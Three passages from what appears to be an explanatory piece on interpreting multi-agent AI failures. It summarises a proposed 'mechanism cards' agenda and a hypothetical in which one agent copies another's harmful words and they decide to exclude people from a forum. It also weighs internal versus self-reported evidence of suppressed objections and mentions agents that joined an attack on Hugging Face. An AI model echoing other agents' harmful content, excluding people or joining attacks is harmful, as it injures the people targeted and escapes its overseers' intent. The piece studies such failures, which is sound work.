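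Lee and colleagues propose recording the results on "mechanism cards". Each card would name the components responsible for a failure, give the causal evidence, show how information passes between agents, and list testable predictions and places to intervene. In their hypothetical example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum. A component in one agent copies the other's harmful words, and weakening that component prevents the decision to exclude. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that analysing large groups of agents would take a lot of computing power, and that findings may not carry over to other systems.

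An internal account isn't automatically more trustworthy than a self-report, because a flexible enough alignment map can make a false account fit. Finding an objection in B's activations wouldn't show that B had suppressed it under pressure. To support that claim, an experimenter would have to vary the pressure while keeping the proposal the same, and check whether the objection then affects B's reply.

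How closely a user needs to examine an agent's internals depends on what they need to predict. Someone who wants to know whether deleting a post would have stopped an agent from joining an attack only needs to delete the post and run the agent again. Internal evidence is more valuable when nobody can test the relevant situation, or when two explanations fit every message and differ only in what they predict the agent would do next. Such evidence is also harder to get. METR could neither question most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face further nor examine their internals.
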